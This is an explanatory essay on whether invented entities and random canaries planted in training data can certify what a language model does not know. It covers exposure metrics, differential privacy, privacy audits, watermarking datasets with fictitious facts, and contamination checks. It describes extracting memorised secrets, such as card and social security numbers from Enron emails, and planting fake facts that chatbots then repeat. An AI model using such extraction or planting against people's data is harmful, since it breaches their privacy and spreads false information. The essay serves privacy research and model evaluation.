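# Whether planted fictional entities in training data can certify what a model does not know

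## What it would take to show that a model does not know something

A fictional entity is a person, place, thing or event that researchers invent to test what a language model has learned from its training data, the text used to build it. No true facts about the entity exist. Researchers create a set of these entities and randomly split it into two groups. They add descriptions of the planted group to the training data and keep the withheld group out. If the model answers questions about the planted group better than chance, and better than it does for the withheld group, the planted text must be the reason. Many evaluations also use the withheld group as ground truth for ignorance, but the assumption that the model cannot know the answers to questions about that group needs more support than it usually gets.

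Publishers used a similar idea long before there were models to train. Mapmakers drew streets and villages that did not exist, and the 1975 *New Columbia Encyclopedia* included a biography of a fictional person so that rivals who copied the entry could be caught. One invented village, Agloe in New York State, later gave its name to a real fishing lodge nearby.

Suppose a team invents 200 composers. It picks each composer's birthplace at random from a list of 100 towns, so that nothing in the composer's name or music points to the town. Then it writes biographies of 100 of the composers, chosen at random, and mixes them into a model's training data. The other 100 composers exist only in a file on the team's disk. After training, the team asks the model where each of the 200 was born.

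Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built a much larger version of this. They generated 100,000 fictional people and randomly drew each one's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, each independently of the rest. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same design because a model can predict a randomly drawn attribute well only if it has learned it, which is also why the design is useful here.

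### What training leaves behind

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers train it on a very large body of text. At each token they adjust the model's numerical parameters slightly, so that the token which actually followed becomes more probable. The quantity they push down is the loss. For a text of n tokens it is

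loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second in view of the first, and so on. Take the sentence "Odrin Kessavel was born in", with one of the invented composers as its subject, and treat the town as a single token. A model that has somehow grasped the list of 100 towns, and nothing else, can do no better on average than to give each of them 1 percent, which makes the loss on the right town ln 100, or about 4.6. A model that has absorbed Kessavel's biography might give the right town 90 percent, for a loss of about 0.1. Low loss alone does not prove that a model has met a text, though, because some texts are easy to predict for anyone.

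Training produces no list of the facts a model has learned, so a developer who wants to know whether it knows something can ask it or search the training data. Outsiders usually can't search the data because they have no access to it. Even a complete search may not settle the question, because a model often can't give an answer that its training data contains. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, studied a family of small models whose main training corpus, 97 million web documents, is public. They took 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, searched the 100 best-matching documents for each answer, and had another model check that the passage really answered the question. They found such a passage for 66 percent of the questions. On those questions, the models with about two billion parameters were right only 20 to 28 percent of the time, and the smallest ones, with about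 560 million, were right around 1 percent of the time or less.

The absence of a match was more predictive. When the search found no match, one of the two-billion-parameter models gave the exact answer to 0.8 percent of the questions. But the search looked only for the exact wording of the answer in 100 retrieved documents, so it would have missed a page that worded the answer differently.

### Three senses of "does not know"

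*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) remarks that researchers have no well-defined notion of knowledge for language models, so they have no well-defined notion of ignorance either. The claim that a model does not know where Kessavel was born may mean any of three things.

Someone who says a model does not know a fact may mean that the fact was *absent* from its training data. In principle, one could settle this by examining the data, without running the model.

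They may mean *no trace*: the model behaves like a reference model, one that developers trained in the same way but without the data in question. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, gave this idea an exact form. For a text x,

mem(x) = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x)

where the score is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly. To estimate it they trained 400 models on each of three datasets, every model on a random quarter of about two million documents, so that each document had roughly 100 models that had seen it and 300 that had not. An old press report set entirely in capitals scored 0.65. A page of boilerplate about new stock options scored 0.04, since the web holds a great many pages like it and a model that missed this one had learned from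 the others.

The boilerplate page shows a gap in the definition. A score near zero means that the particular text made no difference, but the reference model may have learned the same content from other texts. This is a constant problem with real facts, but it nearly disappears with an invented composer, because no other source mentions the composer.

Or they may mean *no recall*, where no reasonable questioning gets the model to state the fact. This is what users notice and what most evaluations measure.

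A fact can be in the data and leave no trace. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models, one on an ordinary web corpus and its twin on the same corpus with extra passages, biographies and test questions inserted. In some runs they inserted the extra text only during the first quarter of training. By the end the model had forgotten it, at least as far as their tests could tell. (They are careful to call those tests a lower limit on what a model has memorised.)

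A model can also know something that its training data never stated. In an experiment from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers further trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance and direction of "City 50337" from known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement gave the city's real name, so a search of the training data for "City 50337 is Paris" would have found nothing. The model could still identify the city as Paris afterwards, and it answered questions about the city's country and food correctly more often than chance, though not reliably.

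A model can fail to recall a fact even when training has plainly left a trace of it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on a single biography of each person, which it learned well enough to reproduce. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. It got almost none right, however large the model or long the training. When they supplied the same facts in several wordings, accuracy rose sharply. The result of questioning a model therefore depends on how the training data presented the fact. It also depends on the direction of the question. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs under randomly assigned usernames and found that their models did little better than guessing when given a username and asked to pick the user's personality from ten descriptions. When asked instead to pick the username that fitted a description, their largest model was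 right up to 34 percent of the time.

A certificate of ignorance is evidence, with a stated error rate, that a model does not know a given fact. It is of little use until its issuer says which of these senses of not knowing it covers. The one to aim for is no trace, which means that the model behaves in every respect like one that was never trained on text about Kessavel, so even a cleverer question would reveal nothing. Showing this requires a reference model for comparison, which is hard to get. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, point out that outsiders don't know what a large commercial model was trained on, and that retraining it without one text would cost far too much anyway.

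Withheld entities are a way around this. The team compares how one model treats composers it planted and composers it withheld, rather than how different models treat the same text. The comparison is fair only if the team chose at random which composers to plant. Texts collected afterwards, such as news articles from after the model's cutoff date, differ from the earlier ones in topic and style, and a model may treat them differently for that reason. Zhang, Das and colleagues show that if the random draw is made in advance, one can calculate the false positive rate (how often a test indicates knowledge where there is none) without retraining anything.

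### Planting a fact and the four uses of invented entities

Planting a fact in training data teaches it to the model, so planting seems self-defeating as a way to show that a model does not know something.

The invented disease bixonimania illustrates the worry. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, described the fake eye condition in a few blog posts and in preprints from a nonexistent university, with thanks to colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise. She recounts the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Chatbots would eventually mention bixonimania to a user who complained of pink eyelids, ruled out the usual causes and reported long hours at a screen. A peer-reviewed paper later cited it as an emerging condition. The experiment showed how text gets into these systems, but because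 it succeeded, researchers can no longer use bixonimania as an example of something chatbots don't know.

The puzzle goes away because the planted and withheld composers serve different purposes. The 100 planted composers show that the team's questions draw out knowledge when the model has it, much as a chemist runs a known positive sample alongside the unknown ones. The certificate of ignorance covers only the 100 withheld composers. Since every composer had the same chance of landing in either group, what the team learns about the questions from the planted composers also applies to the withheld ones.

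Suppose the model names the right town for 80 planted composers and for one of 100 withheld composers. Guessing at odds of 1 in 100 would also get about one withheld composer right, and the 80 correct answers show that the questions work. If the model scores one in each group, the team has learned very little, because the questions may be bad. Scores of 80 for the planted composers and 30 for the withheld ones would mean that the withheld facts had leaked or that the towns were easier to guess than the team believed.

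Researchers put invented entities to four uses, and the composers could serve in any of them.

Evaluators can use the withheld fictional entities to test honesty because they know the model has no information about them. When asked about a withheld composer, a model can abstain by saying that it does not know or that there is no such person, or it can fabricate by giving a specific answer with no information behind it. If the composer were real but obscure, the evaluator could not tell whether the model had fabricated its answer or partly remembered it from a page in its training data.

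The planted entities show whether a test works. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each inserted text to appear from 0 to 256 times, and those assigned 0 formed the withheld group. For Wikipedia passages, one large model's loss differed measurably from the baseline at 4 copies, but a test that asked the model to recite the passage detected nothing until 16 copies. An evaluator with only the recitation test would have wrongly reported that the model did not know the passages at 4 copies.

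Unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers can test it by planting fictional entities and then trying to remove them. The best-known dataset for this, TOFU, consists of questions and answers about invented authors. Because experimenters know exactly what they planted, they have some hope of checking what is left.

The last use of planted facts is the one mapmakers made of them, which is to detect copying. An owner who suspects that developers will train on a dataset without permission can plant an invented fact in it and later test their models for that fact. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, invented a dessert called Heritage Pie. They drew its country (Argentina) and its ingredients (pheasant, okra and papaya) from lists of candidates.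 They then wrote 1,000 different documents about the pie and continued the training of a seven-billion-parameter model on a mixture that included them. To test whether the model had learned about the pie, they compared its loss on the planted description with its loss on 1,000 variants in which they had swapped the country and ingredients for others from the lists. The loss on the planted description was 5.4 standard deviations below the average for the variants, where 1.7 would have been enough for significance at the usual 5 percent level. Users of many commercial models cannot see the probabilities needed to calculate loss, so the team also trained the model further on a set of trivia and then asked it plain questions about the pie. It gave the right attribute 76.5 percent of the time.

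### The argument for a certificate

The case for saying that a model does not know where a withheld composer was born runs like this:

1. The composer is invented, so no text about the composer existed before the test.
2. No text about the composer entered the training data.
3. The model could not guess or infer the birthplace.
4. The test would have found the knowledge had it been there.

Therefore the model does not know.

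The first premise makes the second easier to establish. Showing that a real fact is missing from a corpus requires searching for it in every possible wording. An invented fact has one known origin, and the team that invented it can keep the file private. The team still has to check that its names are new, since a made-up composer may share a name with a real one. It also has to keep checking whether the invention has spread, because inventions spread once people can read about them, as Agloe and bixonimania did.

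Zhang, Das and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removes every excerpt of the books from the training data, the resulting model will still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability in those pages than "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles all use the published name. Deleting the original text therefore does not undo the effects of its publication. Withheld composers avoid this problem only while they remain unpublished, so a team that releases its full list with its results has probably made them unusable for testing any later model.

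The composers satisfy the third premise. Their towns were drawn at random, so a model with no information is right 1 time in 100 on average, whatever its guessing habits. Other invented facts often have a less clear chance rate, especially when another language model wrote them. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write documents about made-up events, along with questions on them. They then asked GPT-4o each question with and without the relevant document, and in their multiple-choice tests used only the questions it had failed without the document. Despite this sensible filter, when they trained a model on documents about two thirds of the events, its accuracy also rose on questions about the remaining third, almost as much as on the events it had read about. They could not tell how much of the gain came from learning facts and how much from picking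 up the general style of the material. An evaluator who saw only the improved score on the unseen events might have concluded that documents about those events had leaked into the training data.

The fourth premise concerns sensitivity, the rate at which a test detects knowledge the model has. The planted composers provide an estimate of it, but only for knowledge the model acquired the way it learned about them. If every planted biography appeared in 50 different wordings, a score of 80 out of 100 is little evidence of whether the same questions would detect knowledge of a withheld composer whose name had accidentally appeared once in a forum post.

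The fourth premise is needed because no one can be certain of the first three. If no text about a composer existed or entered the data, and the birthplace can't be guessed or inferred, then the model does not know it and there is no need to ask. But the file may have leaked, or the draw may have had a flaw, and the team would find out through a test of known sensitivity.

Which premises matter most depends on the use. An honesty test with withheld entities relies mostly on the first three. The owner of a marked dataset also needs those three, but to argue that a model did train on the data. They describe how a model that never trained on it would behave, and a model that knows the recipe for Heritage Pie doesn't behave that way. In unlearning, the second premise is false from the start because the experimenters added the text to the training data themselves, so a claim that the model no longer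 knows the fact has to rest almost entirely on the fourth.

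## Randomly chosen canaries and their known error rate

The team that invented the composers knows its chance rate because it drew each birthplace from a list of 100 towns. If the list is much longer, a team can test a model with a single secret. Researchers call such a secret a canary, meaning a random string or fact that they insert in training data to measure whether a model memorises it.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer*. They worried that a model trained on private messages might complete "My social security number is" with a real person's number. In one experiment, they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017", with the nine digits drawn at random, to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. They then computed the probability the model assigned to the sentence with each of the billion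 possible numbers. The planted number ranked first, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, 281265117, which differs from it by one digit.

The planted sentence's low loss would have been weak evidence of memorization on its own, since a model can easily predict some texts it has never seen. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare a canary only with candidates of the same form that were equally likely to be chosen.

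A canary's rank is its position in the sorted list, where rank 1 has the lowest loss. Its exposure, measured in bits, is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

With 1,000,000 candidates, the first term is 19.932. A canary at rank 3 has an exposure of 19.932 − 1.585, or about 18.3 bits. One at rank 400,000 has an exposure of 19.932 − 18.610, or about 1.3 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of candidates that rank at least as high, from 40 percent at 1.3 bits to three in a million at 18.3 bits. A number that nobody planted would therefore reach 1.3 bits or more two times in five.

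Exposure can't exceed log₂ of the number of candidates, which is about 20 bits for a six-digit number and 30 for a nine-digit one, so figures from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable. When a list is too long to score in full, the tester can rank the canary against a random sample of it, or fit a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolate. Extrapolated figures can exceed the true maximum, and their accuracy depends on how well the curve fits.

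An attacker can extract canaries with high enough exposure. For canaries with about a billion possible values, a search algorithm that Carlini and colleagues wrote always recovered the secret when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. They also trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, which contained real card and social security numbers, and extracted three of the ten secrets they examined.

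### Why the false positive rate is known

The rank test reports that a model trained on the canary if the canary's rank is k or better. Zhang, Das and colleagues prove a short lemma about how often this report is wrong. If the canary comes from a list of N candidates, then

false positive rate ≤ k / N

To see why, take any one model that did not train on the canary and sort all N candidates by their loss. At most k of them can have rank k or better (ties can only reduce the number). The owner drew the canary uniformly and independently of this model, so the chance that it is one of those candidates is at most k/N. This bound holds for every model that training might have produced, so it also holds on average over them.

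An owner who wants a false positive rate of 1 percent needs only to see whether the canary ranks in the top 1 percent.

The proof requires a uniform draw, because a "random" number that a person makes up may well be easy for a model to predict. It also requires the model to be independent of the draw, except through the text whose use is in question. If people read the canary and repeat it elsewhere, a model can pick it up without training on the owner's text, as with the Harry Potter books. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in a web page's code, where a crawler will collect it but a reader will not see it.

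The false positive rate describes the whole procedure, including the random draw. Suppose a model has a quirk that gives one particular string a very low loss half the time, whether or not that string was in its training data. An owner who draws that string gets a false alarm about half the time. But the chance of drawing it is only 1 in N, and the bound already accounts for this possibility. Estimates of the false positive rate that use texts collected afterwards lack this guarantee.

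The lemma also applies to the composers. A single birthplace is a weak canary, since even ranking the right town first out of 100 has a false positive rate of 1 percent. A hundred independently drawn birthplaces make a stronger test. If the model has no information about the birthplaces, the chance that it ranks the right town first for five or more of the 100 composers is about 0.3 percent.

### What an ordinary rank leaves open

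A rank near the top is strong evidence that the canary was in the data, because the lemma limits how often a model that never trained on the canary will rank it highly. The lemma does not support reading a middling rank as evidence that the canary was absent, because the random draw does not determine the test's sensitivity, which is how often a model that did train on the canary will rank it highly.

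Carlini and colleagues found such failures in their largest test. They inserted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times in the training data for Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. The data contained about a billion word sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure even though they were in the data. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which puts it in roughly the top thousandth of the candidates.

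An ordinary rank is stronger evidence that a model never trained on the canary when the test is more sensitive. Suppose an owner counts a rank in the top 10,000 of a million candidates as a detection, for a false positive rate of 1 percent. A model that never trained on the canary will get an ordinary rank at least 99 times in 100. If the test detects only 10 in 100 of the canaries that are in the data, a model that did train on the canary will get an ordinary rank 90 times in 100, so the result hardly distinguishes the two. If the test detects 95 in 100, an ordinary rank is about 20 times as likely from a model that never trained on the canary as from one that did.

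Ranking is more sensitive than checking whether the model outputs the secret. In the first experiment, the canary ranked first of a billion, but after "The random number is" the model gave the highest probability to 0, and the canary began with 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) measures ranking and output separately in models further trained on texts with planted codes, because comparing likelihoods can pick up slight memorisation that the models' answers don't reveal.

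The lemma holds even if the model knows some of the candidates that were not planted. One of them could be a telephone number that appears throughout the training data, and the bound would still hold because that number was no more likely than any other to be drawn. The test would lose a little sensitivity, since the telephone number might rank first. So a valid test is not evidence that the model knows nothing about the unplanted candidates. Planting one candidate can also affect similar ones. In the experiment with the billion numbers, the runners-up were nearly all slight variants of the canary, and the model gave them high probability because it had trained on a similar number.

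The random draw certifies the comparison between the planted candidate and the unchosen ones, which show how the model would have treated the planted one if nobody had planted it.

Random choice can certify more about a secret that someone draws and then keeps back, such as the birthplace of a withheld composer. If the file has stayed sealed, the model is independent of the draw, and so is anything computed from the model, whether by asking it questions, ranking towns by loss or reading its parameters. On average, no method can then name the right town more than 1 time in 100. This exact limit certifies ignorance in the sense that the model holds no trace of the secret. The certificate rests entirely on the draw and the sealed file, and the questions only check whether the file stayed sealed. Five right answers out of 100 would be good reason to think that the file had leaked, but one right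 answer would not rule out that a single biography had.

### Invented facts as canaries

A random string makes a clean test but is easy to remove. Developers routinely delete repeated text from their training data, and a developer who wanted to hide the use of a dataset could search for odd strings. Cui and colleagues devised the Heritage Pie to avoid this problem.

The researchers start from FrameNet, a database that sorts words by the kinds of things and situations they describe, and pick a category such as food or clothing. A language model invents a plausible name for a new member of the category and lists 50 candidates for each attribute. The researchers then draw one candidate at random from each list. Four lists of 50 allow 6.25 million combinations, so the pie's recipe is in effect a canary written in ordinary prose.

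The 25 disguised pie documents got past both filters tested. The longest phrase that recurred among them was "The Heritage Pie is a", which appeared only five times. A standard filter for exact repeats removed about half of the templated passages that other researchers had proposed as marks. It missed random strings of ten characters, but the second filter, which looked for phrases of unusual frequency and loss, caught those too.

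The team asked the model its plain questions about each attribute 100 times, with different random seeds, and counted the answers that contained the right country or ingredient. For comparison, it rescored the same answers as though other random combinations of attributes had been correct. The real score of 76.5 percent was 15.8 standard deviations above the average of these control scores. A model with a general tendency to answer "Argentina" would get some credit here, but the country was chosen at random, so that tendency is unlikely to favour the owner.

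The earlier loss test makes an additional assumption by using a normal curve to convert the gap between the planted description and its 1,000 variants into a probability. At 5.4 standard deviations, the curve gives a chance of about 4 in 100 million, but a thousand samples can't confirm its shape that far out. Under the lemma, a description that beat all 1,000 variants would have a false positive rate of at most 1 in 1,001. This bound is weaker, but the owner could defend it without assuming anything about the curve.

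The mark also survived some later training. After one pass over a single dataset of trivia questions, the gap in loss shrank only to 4.6 standard deviations. Commercial models, however, go through much more training than this.

Cui and colleagues' results suggest that a nonsignificant test result cannot show that a developer did not use the dataset. When they trained small models from scratch on 100 million tokens, they needed 256 pie documents to get a significant result at every document length they tried. With fewer and shorter documents, a model could train on all of them without producing a significant result. Increasing the training data to a billion tokens weakened the signal further. The owner usually has no way to measure how many copies a large commercial model would need.

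Even a perfectly sensitive test would not be enough, because a developer might filter out the pie and train on the rest of the dataset. The model would then have learned from the dataset without learning anything about the pie.

### Limiting what a model can learn by proof

Differential privacy comes at the problem from the other side. Instead of testing a finished model for traces of a record, the developer trains it by a method that provably limits the trace any one record can leave. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in that one contains a certain record and the other does not. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

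P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must hold whichever of the two datasets contains the record. When ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference, and larger values allow it a larger effect. The bound provides a comparison with a reference model by proof, and it is attractive as a certificate because it holds for every set S. S could be the set of models that name Kessavel's birthplace when asked, or that give it a low loss, or that fail some test nobody has invented yet.

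At each step, the usual method of differentially private training computes an adjustment for each example in the batch, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, adds them up, and adds enough random noise to mask any single one. Carlini and colleagues tried this on their number canary. Ordinary training had given an exposure of 31, enough to extract the number. With ε at 0.65, exposure fell to 1.1. But it was also only 2.8 with ε at a billion, where the inequality provides no meaningful guarantee. The evidence for low exposure in that last model therefore came from their test and not from the proof.

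In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, trained from the start with differential privacy. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, give the guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They write that if information about a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". The technical report, also called *VaultGemma* (2025), describes a test in which Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50, exactly or nearly. The test detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy showed some.

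"Essentially" leaves room for a sizeable difference. Suppose that a model trained without Kessavel's biography would name the right town 1 percent of the time. Since e² is about 7.4, the proof allows a model trained with the biography in one sequence to name it up to 7.4 percent of the time. The real figure could be much lower.

### Why repetition undoes the guarantee

The ceiling rises quickly if the fact appears in more than one sequence. Comparing a dataset that has two copies with one that has none requires applying the inequality twice, removing one copy each time. The factor becomes e² × e², or about 55, so the permitted rate for Kessavel's town rises from 7.4 to 55 percent. A third copy brings the factor to about 403, which puts the ceiling above 100 percent, so the guarantee no longer limits the rate. In general, k copies turn e^ε into e^(kε), and the δ term grows as well.

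A fact can appear in more than one training sequence even when it has only one source. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate record under the guarantee. Splitting a long biography into sequences could also put the birthplace in two of them. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that if many sequences contain information about a fact, the model will generally be able to supply it.

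Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma on text of this kind, using about 14,500 passages that each occurred at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Given the first 50 tokens of each passage, VaultGemma completed the next 50 exactly for 7.6 percent of them. Gemma 2, a model about twice the size that Google trained on the same mixture without differential privacy, did so for 10.9 percent. In one case VaultGemma reproduced the second half of a cryptographic hash, which a model could not guess. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not count how often the passages occurred in it. Their result is compatible with Google's because Google sampled its test passages uniformly, so most of them were probably rare.

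A model may still not have learned a fact even when the privacy guarantee no longer proves its ignorance. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts of the form "the capital of X is Y". Without differential privacy, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even with 60 repetitions per pass, or 900 in all, although the inequality had stopped offering any useful protection well before 900 copies. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, and GPT-2 trained on a small dataset is very different from VaultGemma.

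Proving that a model does not know something also does not ensure that its answers will disclose this. When Ramesh and colleagues asked VaultGemma to write encyclopedia articles on recent scientific topics, 39.5 percent of its claims were accurate, even though it had probably trained on articles about those topics. GPT-2 XL, an older model whose training data predated those articles, scored 39.1 percent.

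### Auditing the guarantee with canaries

A proof of differential privacy applies to the method on paper, and a bug in the code can leave the trained model without that protection. To check for this, an auditor plants some of a set of canaries in the training data, tries to tell from the trained model which ones were included, and calculates how large ε must be for that much success to be possible. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes the proof as giving an upper bound on ε and the audit as giving a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the proof or the code contains a mistake.

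Earlier audits needed hundreds of training runs to estimate the two probabilities in the inequality. Steinke and colleagues get by with one. They prepare many canaries and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor guesses how the coins fell and may skip the doubtful ones. If the method is differentially private with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most

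e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

The highest expected guessing accuracy is one half at ε = 0, the same as a coin flip, and about 88 percent at ε = 2. An auditor who makes 1,000 guesses and gets more than about 920 right can therefore reject the claim that ε is 2 or less, at 95 percent confidence. An auditor who gets 600 right can conclude only that ε is at least about 0.25, and the true value could still be 2 or 8.

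The gap between the two bounds can be wide in practice. Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier for which the proof gave ε ≤ 4, and with access to every intermediate state of training they showed that ε was at least 1.8. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports audits of image models trained at ε = 8. Random canaries gave lower bounds of about 0.15 or less, and canaries designed to be as detectable as possible raised that to 0.39. Treating these lower bounds as estimates of ε would make the models seem far more private than the proof guarantees. Part of the gap is due to the method itself, since *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) finds that the one-run bound is not tight in general, even for a simple procedure that adds random noise to a number. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) aims to get more information from a single run by proving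 that canary scores approach a normal distribution.

An audit has the same asymmetry as the rank test. Telling the planted canaries from the withheld ones proves that the model retained something, but failing to do so may only mean that the canaries or the attack were weak. Certifying ignorance requires an upper bound on what the model retained, and here only the proof provides one.

Audits are still useful where the proof doesn't apply, as with repeated facts. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) further trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the Enron emails with 3,000 canaries mixed in, and kept 3,000 more from the same source as controls. The canaries were synthetic emails, written by a language model at a setting that favours unlikely words. They were meant to be odd enough to have a detectable effect on the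 trained model but close enough to real email for it to learn them. The researchers scored each canary by how much its log-probability rose during the training, which removes the advantage of text that was easy to predict from the start. In a second test, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary, asked for the next 10, and subtracted its successes on the withheld canaries from those on the planted ones to correct for lucky guesses. Because the canaries contain nobody's private data, they can also insert them several times and measure what leaks when a small group of records shares the same secret.

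## Checking whether an invented entity is in the training data

The owner of a canary knows where it went because they planted it, but an evaluator who relies on withheld entities has to establish that no text about them existed before the test and that none entered the training data. These are the first two premises of the argument for a certificate. A team that keeps 100 invented composers in a sealed file has good grounds for both. An evaluator who builds names from pieces of real ones, or borrows a published list, has to check whether both premises hold.

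An evaluator can search the training data if they are public. Otherwise, the evaluator can only test the model for marks that someone left in the data beforehand.

### Searching for a name

Infini-gram searches corpora of trillions of tokens using a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of "Odrin Kessavel" are therefore next to one another in the list. The program finds them by repeatedly halving the section left to search, which takes about 41 halvings for two trillion positions.

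Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made about 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. They used Infini-gram to search for them in Dolma v1.7, an open corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and discarded any that occurred there. Infini-gram is case-sensitive, so they searched for each name in four forms: as generated, all in capitals, all in lower case, and with every word capitalised. The search would still miss "pericline circuit", one of their inventions, if it occurred only at the start of a sentence, as "Pericline circuit".

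An exact-match search would miss a name that is misspelled, hyphenated, or transliterated into Russian, and a passage that describes a composer without naming them. These gaps matter less for an invented entity than for a real fact, because someone paraphrasing Kessavel's biography will change every sentence but probably keep the name "Kessavel". Finding no matches for a strange surname is therefore much better evidence that the material is absent from the training data than finding no matches for a sentence.

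A more serious problem is that the evaluator may be searching the wrong corpus. Jung and Gonen tested 21 models but name only one, OLMo-7B, as having trained on Dolma v1.7. For a model trained on other data, zero matches in Dolma means only that the name is rare in a large sample of public text. A corpus also lacks text written after it was collected, which later models can train on. Even for OLMo, a search of Dolma doesn't cover all the training data, because Jung and Gonen used a version that its developers had later tuned on other data to follow instructions.

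A newly invented name can also describe something that already exists. Another of the generated terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, so a model that explains the term as a skin inflammation caused by levamisole is interpreting it much as a doctor would. A team can reduce this risk by searching for the parts of a name as well as the whole. It should also be wary of letting a language model choose the names, because models tend to repeat a few names when asked to invent them, and two teams that ask the same model may end up with the same invented composer.

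### Completing text that was never in the data

Developers usually check for overlap between training and test data by looking for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens or characters. OpenAI used runs of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta used runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) showed how much such a check can miss.

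Researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each case in which it produced the next 25 exactly. They found 151,598 of these 50-token passages, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of the passages.

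Liu and colleagues searched the original corpus for near copies of a random sample of the passages that the model could still complete, and found them for every passage. The web is full of famous speeches and stock phrases with a comma moved or a word changed, and a filter for exact copies misses these. When the researchers instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target, the model could still complete only about 1 percent of the passages, and these were increasingly patterns that anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had produced a distinctive passage without a source in its training data.

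Next they tried the reverse. They chose short texts that were too recent to be in their models' training data, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. One method replaced about half the tokens in each version with random ones, leaving no long run of the original intact. A model with half a billion parameters could reproduce a post about tokenization word for word after a little further training on damaged versions of it. A cruder method, which cut the text into small overlapping pieces and padded them with random tokens, mostly failed.

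This complicates the first sense of ignorance, in which a fact is absent from the data, because whether a text is "in" the data now depends on the choice of n. If n is 50, the damaged versions don't count, even though the model learned the text from them, and if n is 1, nearly everything counts. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single n works, and they don't think a better measure of similarity would solve the problem by itself. They argue that the definition ignores information that reaches the model in other ways. Here, someone needed the original article to make the 2,000 damaged versions.

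*What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) illustrates the practical difficulty with a case in which a writer sues a developer and the court orders the developer to hand over its ten trillion training tokens. The writer can search them for his sentences, but the search will miss a paraphrase or a Chinese translation, and comparing meanings across trillions of tokens takes too much compute.

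The result is only a slight problem for the withheld composers. Near copies of a speech exist because people have been copying it for decades, but nobody could have copied a biography in a sealed file without opening the file. In both of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model learned from text that was derived from the original or shared a source with it, so a team that controls the only source does not need a definition of membership. The result is a much bigger problem for an evaluator who labels real passages unseen because they have no n-gram match.

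### Tests for contaminated benchmarks

Researchers who publish benchmarks have worked on the same question for longer. Contamination, the presence of test material in training data, can make a model look far more capable than it is. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes a well-known example. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the site Codeforces and stated that there was no contamination. The paper cites a later check in which GPT-4 solved all 10 of the pre-2021 problems it was given and none of the more recent ones.

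BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks released in 2022, includes a canary string in its files. This is a unique sequence of hexadecimal digits that lets developers find the files and leave them out of training data. Unlike the random numbers that Carlini and colleagues call canaries, the string is mainly meant to trigger a filter. It can also serve as a test, because a model that has not seen the string will not guess it by luck.

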